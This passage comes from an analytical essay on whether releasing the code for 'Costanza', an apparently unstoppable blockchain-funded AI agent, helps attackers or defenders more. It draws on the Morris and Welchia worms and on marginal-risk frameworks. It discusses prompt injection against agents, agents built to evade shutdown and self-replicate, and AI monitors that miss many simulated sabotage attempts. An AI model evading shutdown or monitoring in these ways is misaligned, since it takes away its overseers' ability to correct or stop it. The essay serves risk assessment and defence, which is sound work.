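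An agent could survive a fork in the same way, on a chain that most people had left. But its money would be worth only what the remaining users would pay for it, and an agent like Costanza would need hosts who accepted that money. The coalition would have isolated the agent without destroying it. Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to generally work this way, and call it "quarantine rather than culling". Websites would stop listing the agent, stablecoin issuers would freeze its funds, and services that supply outside data would refuse to deal with it.

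A coalition was easier to form in the case of The DAO because a great deal of money was at stake, everybody knew which contracts held it, and many of the people deciding had lost some of it. An agent that defrauded strangers with no connection to Ethereum would give the network's users less reason to act, even if it did more harm. Users are also unlikely to split the blockchain over a sum as small as $228.

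Qu and colleagues argue that central control, whether by cloud companies, platforms or governments, affects how common self-sovereign agents become, not whether they exist. That is plausible for the class as a whole, because someone may always be willing to host one. But it doesn't show that any particular agent would survive a coalition determined to stop it, and a defender dealing with that agent would be glad to stop it.

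In Costanza's case the coalition could be quite small. Its contract is on Base, which changes its rules through its own procedure, separate from Ethereum's. Upgrades need approval from nine of twelve parties, and the twelve are the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and eleven independent organisations and individuals. According to L2BEAT, a site that tracks blockchains built on Ethereum, Base has controlled its own upgrades since March 2026, when it left an arrangement it had shared with related blockchains. If the operator that orders Base's transactions failed, users could still submit them through Ethereum, according to L2BEAT, so such an outage wouldn't necessarily end Costanza.

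Nine of the twelve parties could in principle approve an upgrade that changed how Base treated a single contract. They would face the same objections as the people who forked Ethereum, and they might well refuse. Coinbase couldn't approve the change alone, and any four of the twelve could block it. But twelve known parties are far easier to bring together than the miners and users of a whole network.

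## What a harmless payload guarantees

Stopping Costanza would take a lot of cooperation, so Russell's case depends heavily on nobody ever needing to stop it. He argues that nobody will, because the worst the agent can do is make bad donations.

The word "harmless" could mean that the copy of Costanza now running does no harm, that the machinery underneath does no harm by itself, or that the copies other people make will do no harm. The first does not guarantee the other two. A vending machine that sells harmless chocolate could still topple over, and somebody else could sell something harmful from the same model.

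Russell's evidence is the short list of actions that Costanza's contract will carry out. That list limits the running copy but not the infrastructure, so anyone who launches another copy can write a different list.

### Four permitted actions

According to lecture slides on agent safety from UT Austin, prompt injection is hard to prevent because a model reads its user's request and an attacker's text as one stream, so it can easily mistake one for the other. In one real case, a single email caused Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, to leak files. The slides describe each such attack as pairing an untrusted source, such as an email, with a "dangerous sink", something the agent can use to cause damage, such as a network connection.

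Costanza reads untrusted messages from donors, but Russell left out nearly all the dangerous actions those messages could trigger. A message that took over the model completely could still only make it donate, invest, change its referral commissions or do nothing. This is better protection than a record of good behaviour, because a model that resisted a thousand manipulative messages might still follow the next one, while the contract blocks forbidden actions whatever the message says.

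The lack of an operator helps here too. Russell can't stop Costanza, but he also can't add a fifth action if he changes his mind, and neither can someone who steals his passwords.

However, the limit is only as reliable as the code that enforces it. A flaw in The DAO's code let an attacker drain investors' funds. Costanza's contract could also contain a flaw that no reviewer has caught, which could allow actions that aren't on the published list.

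The permitted actions also involve other people's money. The agent could put its whole treasury into a worthless investment, or pay absurdly generous commissions, without exceeding its limits. This hardly matters with $228 in the treasury, but if donors had given $10 million, the same four actions could lose millions. The list restricts only the kinds of action the agent can take, so the possible loss grows with the donations. Donors knowingly accept some of this risk, although probably few read the contract first.

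No one can step in after a mistake, either. Suppose a charity that Costanza supports turned out to be a fraud. The trustees of an ordinary fund would cancel the next payment. Costanza has no trustees, so the payments would stop only if the model detected the fraud itself or responded to a donor's message about it. A swindler trying to redirect the money would use the same channel, and the model would have to distinguish real warnings from false ones.

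None of this makes Costanza dangerous to the general public. Russell's claim is close to true for the running copy, which poses a small risk to donors and to the charities that would otherwise have received the money.

### A file with nothing to misuse

Anti-virus researchers faced a similar problem long before Russell did. Their customers kept asking for a real virus to check that the software worked. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, a guide from EICAR, a European anti-virus research institute, compares using one to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

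The researchers agreed on a substitute, the EICAR file, which is about as harmless as software gets. Anti-virus products treat this 68-character file as a virus, but running it only prints a short message. It contains no viral code, so a person who copies it gets nothing they could turn into a weapon. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, wrote that people can safely copy it to any computer, though he added that some had misused the alert it sets off.

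The drawback of the harmless test file is that it teaches people very little about viruses. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), published by AMTSO, an industry body that sets testing standards, says the file is meant to check that security software is installed and active. The security company Webroot compares it to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't show the owner how good the detector is.

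An equally inert version of Costanza would be a program that printed "I can't be turned off". It would be harmless, but it wouldn't convince anyone that an unstoppable agent is possible. To show that, Russell needed infrastructure that worked, which is also useful to anyone who copies it. Biologists face a related choice when they study a harmless stand-in for a dangerous microbe.

### A worm with no destructive payload

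On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit said his goal was to demonstrate how inadequate network security was.

The Morris worm had no destructive payload. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who had helped to fight the outbreak, found no code in the worm that would explicitly damage a computer. He thought Morris could easily have added some. Morris meant the worm to use so little computing time that it wouldn't interfere with anybody's work.

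The damage came largely from a feature Morris added to make the worm harder to stop. Before copying itself onto a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already there, and normally moved on if the computer reported one. Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them always report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh such report. A computer that reported a copy 70 times would end up with ten extra copies, all competing for its processor.

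Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check whether a computer was already infected. On one machine at the University of Utah, the load, a measure of how many tasks are competing to run, reached 100 when it was normally below 10. Many computers crashed or became too slow to use. When Morris saw this, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The worm had clogged the network so much that, by Spafford's account, the message took well over 24 hours to get through.

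Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The internet had about 60,000 computers, and

0.10 × 60,000 = 6,000

This estimate assumes that MIT was typical, but the auditors pointed out that other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford estimated 3,000 to 6,000.

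Estimates of the cost are even rougher. The Harvard researcher put the total between $100,000 and $10 million. The court reported costs of $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Two government laboratories told the auditors they had lost $72,500 and $100,000. Most of this was staff time. The worm deleted no files and revealed no passwords.

For that reason some people called it benign. But computer experts told the auditors that with slight changes it could have erased files, or secretly altered them for weeks. The worm did damage without a harmful payload, and someone else could easily have added one.

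Unlike the worm, Costanza runs only on computers whose owners bid for the work, so it can't overload a stranger's machine. Each run also costs it money, and $228 wouldn't pay for much damage. The comparison is still uncomfortable for Russell, because Morris's precaution against being stopped caused much of the trouble, and somebody who had inspected only the worm's payload would have found nothing to worry about.

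### Whether good intentions were a defence

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The law made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and cause damage or keep legitimate users out, if the losses came to $1,000 or more. Morris appealed, arguing in part that he had not intended the damage.

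The main issue in the appeal was whether the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, as Morris argued. The government pointed to a comma that seemed to separate the two, but the judges found the comma inconclusive and looked at the law's history. The 1984 version had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for what followed. In 1986, Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. The judges concluded that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris intended the access.

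Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authorisation, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this too, because he had used flaws in an email program and a directory program to get into other computers, which was unrelated to the programs' intended function. The worm had also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

The ruling is no precedent against Russell, because it is about a single statute on breaking into computers and Costanza doesn't break into anything. The moral question is similar, though. Morris chose to break in and hoped that nothing bad would follow, and the court held that the choice was enough to make him responsible for the damage. Russell chose to publish machinery that he says could run almost any agent without an off switch, and hoping that people will use it well doesn't protect him from blame if they don't.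 He does have a defence that Morris lacked, because somebody else would have to decide to build a harmful copy of Costanza.

### A worm that tried to help

In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, someone released another worm, Welchia, with a payload that was meant to do good. Welchia got in through the same flaw, tried to download Microsoft's patch and removed Blaster if it was there (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*).

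The US Navy's anti-virus software had recognised Blaster and kept it out, and the Navy was testing Microsoft's patch and preparing to install it. But the software didn't recognise Welchia, a worm meant to remove Blaster. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia infected thousands of the Navy's computers and nearly halted web services on 50,000.

Welchia's damage also came from its spreading. The security company Symantec (2003) reported that the worm was flooding large companies' internal networks with traffic as it spread, and preventing their staff from cleaning up after Blaster. Rowe (2003), at Oakland University in Michigan, told a mailing list for university security staff that the worm had "effectively stopped all traffic" there, although a power cut had made things worse.

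People have probably blamed Welchia for too much. In September 2003, the system that checks US visa applicants against lists of suspected terrorists and criminals went down for several hours. CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that officials had found Welchia in one facility, but it was unclear which virus was responsible. According to IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, the State Department said its own security precautions were the only cause of the interruption. Even so, officials take such precautions because they can't count on an uninvited program to behave as its author intended.

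The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003) argued that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) objected more generally in *Benevolent Worms*, repeating his earlier argument that nobody should call a worm good or bad because of its payload, since the way it spreads is bad in itself. In a later essay with the same title, Schneier (2008) added that patching people's computers without their consent is wrong.

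Costanza avoids both of Schneier's objections because it doesn't spread and its hosts choose to run it. That makes a good case that its machinery does no harm by itself, but the case depends on the hosts' consent and the cost of each run. Costanza would burden its hosts no more if it spent its money on something harmful.

An older objection fits Costanza better. In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Bontchev listed lack of control among the reasons people regard even well-meant viruses as harmful. Computer Knowledge's *Are There Good Viruses?* explains this to mean that whoever releases a virus cannot control how it spreads. Russell similarly cannot control who copies his code or what they do with it.

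The Welchia worm was designed to remove itself once 2004 began. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, estimated that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by then, and said the worm seemed to have disappeared from the rest when those machines restarted. Most of the clean-up therefore depended on an expiry date, which Costanza doesn't have.

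### What Russell's limit means for copies

People who copy the code can remove the limit without defeating any safeguard, because they write the rules for their own agent. A developer can try to make copies safer, but Russell's limit does not do this. Hidden Tear's developer, who released it as sample ransomware for teaching, said he had built in a weakness so that victims of misuse could recover their files.

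### What a harmless payload is still good for

Russell could reply that his choice of payload is evidence of good faith. He built an agent that could have done almost anything with its money, and he had it give the money away. Anyone can confirm this by reading the contract, which makes it better evidence than a promise.

A harmless payload can show that someone didn't want to do harm with one program, but not that they thought carefully about the next, since a careless person could also have chosen a charitable purpose. Spafford accepted that the lack of destructive code suggested Morris hadn't set out to destroy anything. But he was puzzled that so many people claimed to know Morris wanted to demonstrate something about security, when they had little to go on except the program's behaviour. He also warned that excusing damage whenever its author claims to have meant well may encourage more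 of it.

A stronger reply is that a harmless payload lets people study a live system without harming anyone. Researchers can watch whether hosts keep bidding, how strangers try to influence the model, and how long the money lasts. They couldn't observe any of this with an inert file. It is also much easier than studying a harmful program after its release. The morning after Morris released his worm, Spafford's computers were so overloaded that he couldn't read the email warning him about it, and he asked for a restart because he thought the hardware was faulty.

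This benefit would justify running Costanza even if nobody learned much. It is a weaker reason to publish the code, because people can watch the agent without it.

The harmless payload also limits what observers can learn from Costanza. A host willing to run a charity for a few dollars might refuse to run a fraud, or might charge far more. More importantly, nobody has a good reason to try to stop Costanza. Exchanges have no reason to refuse its money, and the parties that control Base have no reason to consider intervening. Costanza can show that an agent keeps running when its maker can't switch it off and everybody else leaves it alone. As long as it behaves well, probably no one will find out whether it would survive a serious attempt to stop it.

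## What attackers gain from the release

Anyone who copies Costanza can replace its four permitted actions with others, so the case for publishing it depends heavily on the claim that it gives attackers little they didn't already have.

### Measuring what a release adds

The debate over open-weight models produced a method for assessing marginal uplift, meaning the abilities that a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines "marginal risk" as the extent to which open models increase society's risk from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but this adds little risk by itself because such information is also on the internet.

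Marginal risk depends on defences as well as uplift. If a new tool let a criminal write twice as many phishing emails but spam filters caught them all, the added ability would do the public almost no harm.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the risk a release adds. An analyst names the misuse, including the likely attackers and their resources, and describes the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The analyst then looks for evidence that the release adds risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they hadn't shown that open models increased the risk. Russell's launch post would also be incomplete, since it doesn't identify the possible attackers.

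Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They judged the added risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but once someone shared a model already adapted to the purpose, people with no expertise could make them much more easily. Since the risk grew even though Photoshop was already available, Russell's defenders need to show more than that Costanza's parts were already public.

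The method doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, and it covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse. It therefore leaves out the harm that a well-meant unstoppable agent could do.

### Little compared with what?

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. Much of the criticism since then concerns the baseline with which an analyst compares the release.

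*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the post-AI baseline, each new model can seem to add little risk even as the total becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release only against earlier ones, which nobody can withdraw. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some AI companies' safety frameworks let them relax their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

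The same thing could happen with the code for agents. Suppose that building an unstoppable agent from nothing takes a developer twelve months, and that each of five public projects removes 15% of the work that remains. After the fifth, the job takes

12 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 5.3 months

The projects together cut the work by more than half, but none saved more than 1.8 months on its own, so each of the five developers could say they had added little.

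A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* objects on moral grounds as well. It imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and denies that a second laboratory just as careless would make the first one's conduct acceptable. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The chance of catastrophe is then

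(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

With two developers the figure would be 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The third developer makes little difference, but all three are still behaving terribly.

The fair baseline for Costanza is what was already public in May 2026, because the premise is about one release and whether Russell's decision to publish it made matters worse. Deciding whether developers in general should publish such code requires a comparison with a world in which none of them do, so a verdict in Russell's favour wouldn't excuse the next developer who does.

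### What was already public, and what was new

An attacker could get four things from the release: the idea, proof that it works, a complete system, and the time they would otherwise have spent building one.

The idea was not new. Hu and colleagues trace the trend for agents with their own wallets to June 2024, when a chatbot called Truth Terminal appeared. It later became the first chatbot to be a crypto millionaire. By December 2024, such agents had a total market value of $10 billion, and by September 2025 there were thousands of them. Developers could use ElizaOS, the framework behind Spore.fun, or a toolkit that required little programming. Costanza's bounty for hosts may have been new, but Russell's whitepaper covers the design, so attackers could have learned of it even if he had kept the code private.

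TEE_HEE, Spore.fun and Automaton had each shown part of the idea working, but their makers could still stop them. Costanza gave stronger evidence by showing that a maker can give up control and leave the agent running. This is useful to someone deciding whether to spend months on a project that might fail. But the evidence came mostly from the live agent, not from the code.

Only Russell's code provides a complete system, so the earlier projects are weaker evidence for Russell on this point. Automaton was also open-source, as COAI Research's *Position* notes, but it depended on its maker's servers. Combining the parts can be hard even when they are easy to obtain, so Russell's code gives a new ability to someone who could never have assembled them, rather than just saving them time.

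Costanza is still less convenient for attackers than the image models, many of which run on a phone or a laptop. A copy of Costanza does nothing until someone has put money in it and strangers have agreed to host it.

Skilled attackers could have built such an agent anyway, so the release only saves them time. The premise that the release is harmless therefore holds up well for them, but poorly for unskilled attackers, who could not have built one themselves.

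### Who gains most

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) sorts the people who might misuse an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources rivaling those of the model's developer. An open release reaches all four groups at once, with no way to exclude any of them.

Curious amateurs gain the most from Costanza's code because they were furthest from building anything like it. Few of them want to hurt anyone, but a mistake may be enough to cause harm, because they could not shut down a misbehaving copy of Costanza as they could an ordinary agent. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release such agents purely as open-ended experiments, as happened with Bitcoin.

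A profit-seeking criminal has more skill, or can pay for it, and already has cheaper ways to make money. Qu and colleagues cite research on how language models help with spam, phishing and other kinds of deception, none of which requires an agent that its owner can't stop. A criminal who gives up control of an agent may also give up the income. But Qu and colleagues argue that independence can make an agent more profitable, because account suspensions and policy changes do less damage to it. The release is therefore a modest help to a criminal whose accounts companies keep closing.

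A state gains the least. It can pay a team of programmers, so saving a couple of months of one developer's work matters little to it, and it usually wants to be able to call off its own operations. Using public code might make its involvement harder to prove, but other open-source software could give it much of the same deniability.

These differences may not last, because skilled people can pass their work on. Tse and colleagues warn that a professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Similarly, one competent person could adapt Costanza to a harmful purpose and share the new version with people who could never have made it. That person would deserve more blame than Russell, but Russell would have made the work easier.

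Nobody can yet reliably measure how much the release helps attackers. Researchers have studied open-weight models far more than agent infrastructure, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes even those models' added risk compared with closed models as unclear. Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what was available before. Researchers could test Costanza directly by timing people of different skill levels as they build a harmless agent of this kind, half with Russell's code and half without.

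### Whether keeping code private still protects anything

The labour attackers save by using released code is worth less now that AI models have made programming much cheaper. In March 2026, Krebs on Security wrote that AI agents were blurring the line between "ninja hacker and novice code jockey". Qu and colleagues mention a team of agents that, with little human guidance, produced a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run.

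Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models helped the company's engineers move software from one technical system to another in migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of coding agents, up from 32.4% for the previous version, and that it can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days.

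If a model like this can write its own Costanza from Russell's whitepaper, keeping the code private would only briefly delay an attacker. The evidence suggests it can but doesn't prove it, because none of these results measures whether a model can rebuild an unfamiliar system from a description. Compilers are well understood, with plenty of existing examples to check against, and a migration starts from working software.

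The price of an attempt is unlikely to put anyone off. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needed 100 million tokens of reading and 10 million of writing:

(100 × $8) + (10 × $40) = $1,200

That is far less than most programmers would charge for two months' work, and the price would still be modest if the project took several attempts.

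Testing gives a better reason to think released code still matters. An error in a smart contract could lock up the money or lose it for good, and usually can't be corrected. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 tests its own work, but an amateur can't easily tell whether it has tested the right things. Russell's code has at least run in public with real money in it.

Model companies can also refuse to help, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's filters would flag a project like Costanza, which consists largely of ordinary software. The filters don't cover open-weight models, which research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found to be only 6–12 months behind the best closed ones. Any protection from a closed model's filters is therefore likely to be temporary.

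Russell published his code six months before Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The code probably saved an attacker more work in May than it would in December, so the premise that attackers gain little from it has become easier to defend.

If AI can turn a description into a working system, there is also less reason to publish the code. Russell could have warned cloud companies and regulators with the whitepaper alone, and they could have built their own demonstrations in private. But a detailed whitepaper would then be nearly as useful to an attacker as the code, so a careful developer would have to consider withholding both.

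### Whether an agent could pay its own way

Infrastructure for unstoppable agents would be of limited use if the agents couldn't afford to run on it. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues argued that agents struggle to earn a living, citing a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index. That figure is from October 2025 and is badly out of date.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, mostly freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. An agent receives the original brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The success rate is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate at 15.8%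 in mid-2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

The median project in the index cost $200. If clients paid only for acceptable work, an agent attempting a $200 job would earn, on average, $200 times its success rate.

| Best agent | Success rate | Expected income from a $200 job |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | 15.8% | $31.60 |
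| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $82.60 |

Average revenue of $82.60 per attempt is a profit only if attempts cost less than that on average. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and other models up to $50. An agent that spent $150 per attempt would lose an average of $67.40, while one that spent $50 would make $32.60. These are spending limits, not typical costs, but they show that agents with the same success rate can make or lose money depending on what they spend.

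Better-paid jobs may not solve the problem, because an agent may succeed at them less often. The average project cost $632.60, but the best agent in the original tests succeeded mostly on cheaper ones. It passed 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2% of the money.

The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with the client, and the agents didn't have to find customers or get them to pay. If thousands of agents offered the same service, the price would probably fall, and Qu and colleagues expect such agents to push down freelancers' pay. They also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post before costs.

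Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needn't be good at everything, because it could survive on narrow or occasional profits. An agent that accepted only the jobs it did well would beat the average success rate, but it would have to know which jobs those were. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that passed 17.9% of the projects completed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed only 6.25%. An agent that relied on such a judge would send its clients a lot of bad work.

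Fable 5.2 is also an awkward choice for an unstoppable agent, because Anthropic could refuse the agent access. The 41.3% doesn't show what Costanza's own open-weight model could earn. The barrier has fallen fastest for agents that need a company's permission to run. It will probably fall for agents built on open-weight models too, because those models have trailed the closed ones closely.

Poor earnings limit how many agents could survive and multiply without a sponsor, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who was willing to pay to run one. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about one dollar an hour to operate, or about $8,760 for a year of continuous use. That might deter an amateur, but not a well-funded criminal or a state. An agent that made one decision a day, as Costanza does, could cost much less.

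An agent that can pay its own running costs might keep running after its sponsor loses interest. It might also turn to crime without being asked. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue could discover that illegal work pays better. Russell's code doesn't help an agent find paying work, but as AI models get better at earning money, a ready-made way to keep an agent running becomes more useful to an attacker.

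## What defenders gain from the release

Russell's code helps some attackers, mainly those who couldn't have built the system themselves. Publishing it could still make people safer on balance if defenders gained more. That depends on two of the argument's premises, that defenders have overlooked a real threat and that they can use what they learn about it.

### What decides whether publishing helps

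In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers thought openness was safer. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, and published its code so that others could work on defences. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 to show how easily a malicious person could do the same.

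Both camps borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its caution an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a security term. One of the Brown students objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether security was the right model for AI and listed the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

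How much a publication helps attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. If attackers wouldn't have got it, it matters whether they can absorb and apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further skill. Even purely defensive work can help an attacker, since someone who knows how a detector works may be able to avoid it.

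The people who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range called the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a researcher publishes. Working code, including Costanza's, mostly helps less skilled people, because an expert could rebuild it from the accompanying paper.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that similar work is already public or soon will be. They want each researcher to ask what decision he or she would like to see "rolled out across the whole field". By that standard, Russell couldn't cite Spore.fun in his defence, though the standard is better suited to setting a rule for all developers than to judging one release.

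Defenders might also have learned the same things without the release, and they may not be able to absorb what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between a publication giving defenders an insight that helps them build a defence and warning them that they need one. A warning is worth little to people who are already worried. The benefit also depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to implement. A company can change its own website in an afternoon, but a solution that requires millions of people to change their habits may never spread.

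The framework covers only effects on security, and mainly deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that it could extend to accidents such as the Morris worm.

### Why lessons from software may not carry over

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because software is easy to repair. A company can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less than it seems to.

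Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks. In 2003, a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key for the whole building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He acknowledged that there was no simple, completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Building owners like master keys, and someone would have had to change locks by hand all over the world.

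Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help a neighbouring country build better bunkers.

AI misuse is often hard to defend against because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it would require monitoring a great many ordinary calls. Attackers can also make detection harder by testing their fakes against a detector and discarding those it catches. When Grover's makers filtered out fake articles this way, their detector did worse on the rest.

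Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from examples, without counting outcomes, and wrote before anyone had released an agent like Costanza. Their caution about borrowing rules from another field still seems right.

No vendor can issue a patch for Costanza, because the system works as designed. A hospital that keeps patients' records in an enclave wants the same protection from its cloud company that Costanza has from its hosts. Costanza is therefore closer to the master key case, where the owners had paid for the feature that caused the trouble, than to a software flaw that a company can patch.

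### Whether defenders had missed the threat

Years before Costanza, researchers at AI laboratories were already thinking about agents that resist shutdown. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an analysis of "rogue replication" in 2024. It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes such systems as able to obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt when someone tries to stop them.

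*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares METR's account of the danger with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their concepts differ, but all three list self-replication as a core ability that could make an AI system dangerous.

Two of the leading AI companies have since lowered the priority of self-replication in their safety frameworks, the documents that tie a company's precautions to what its models can do. Anthropic's framework originally required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. In 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards. A critic in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum discussion, complained that the company hadn't explained why. According to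 Air and colleagues, the February 2026 version leaves replication out of the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release.

The companies may think other dangers are more urgent, so these changes don't show that they forgot about the problem. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review of the February version, notes that Anthropic added a category for "high-stakes sabotage", which includes a model manipulating the training of its successors. It also stresses that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. METR had not lost interest either. Its *Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the near-term risk of losing control of AI across the industry.

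The frameworks also cover a different situation from Costanza's. They govern what a company does with its own models, and the main worry behind them was that a capable model would escape its developer. Costanza runs on a model that anyone can download, and its developer launched it on purpose, so no threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI would have delayed the launch.

In 2026, companies have put a lot of work into stopping agents, but most of it assumes that the agent has an operator. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI now has an AI monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The article also describes an "Agent Kill Switch" sold by MuleSoft, which is part of Salesforce. It blocks the credentials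 an agent needs and can halt anything from a single request to a company's whole account.

A kill switch is of little use if nobody knows when to use it, and Anthropic has concentrated on whether an AI monitor can spot sabotage. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, its monitor caught 8 every time, 12 on some attempts, and 20 never.

None of these tools would work on Costanza, which has no staff to alert and no company account to suspend. An older proposal, made in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, might affect it. The proposed chips would run only with a valid licence, so an authority could cut off an AI system's computing power. Axios reports that existing versions would need strengthening against people who tried to get round them, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require the technology.

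Financial regulators seem to have been less prepared than the laboratories. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, a University of Cambridge analysis, Wu (2026) argues that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not anticipate software that makes transactions without human involvement, and that policy is still catching up. Wu published it the week Russell announced Costanza, so it describes the situation Russell wanted to warn about.

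Regulators could have read about the danger earlier, though. Marino and Juels described an agent that is told to increase its holdings and decides to launch a pyramid scheme from a smart contract, which the authorities might struggle to dismantle. Regulators would probably find that easier to picture than a charity with $228.

The premise that defenders had missed a real threat is therefore about half right. AI safety researchers knew that an agent might become impossible to shut down, but they focused mostly on powerful models that escape. Regulators and companies outside AI had more to learn. The most useful thing both groups could learn from Costanza was that a single developer could deliberately launch such an agent with an ordinary model.

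### Who could act, and how

A warning helps only if the people who receive it can act on it, and several kinds of defender have some power over an agent like Costanza.

| Defender | What it could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
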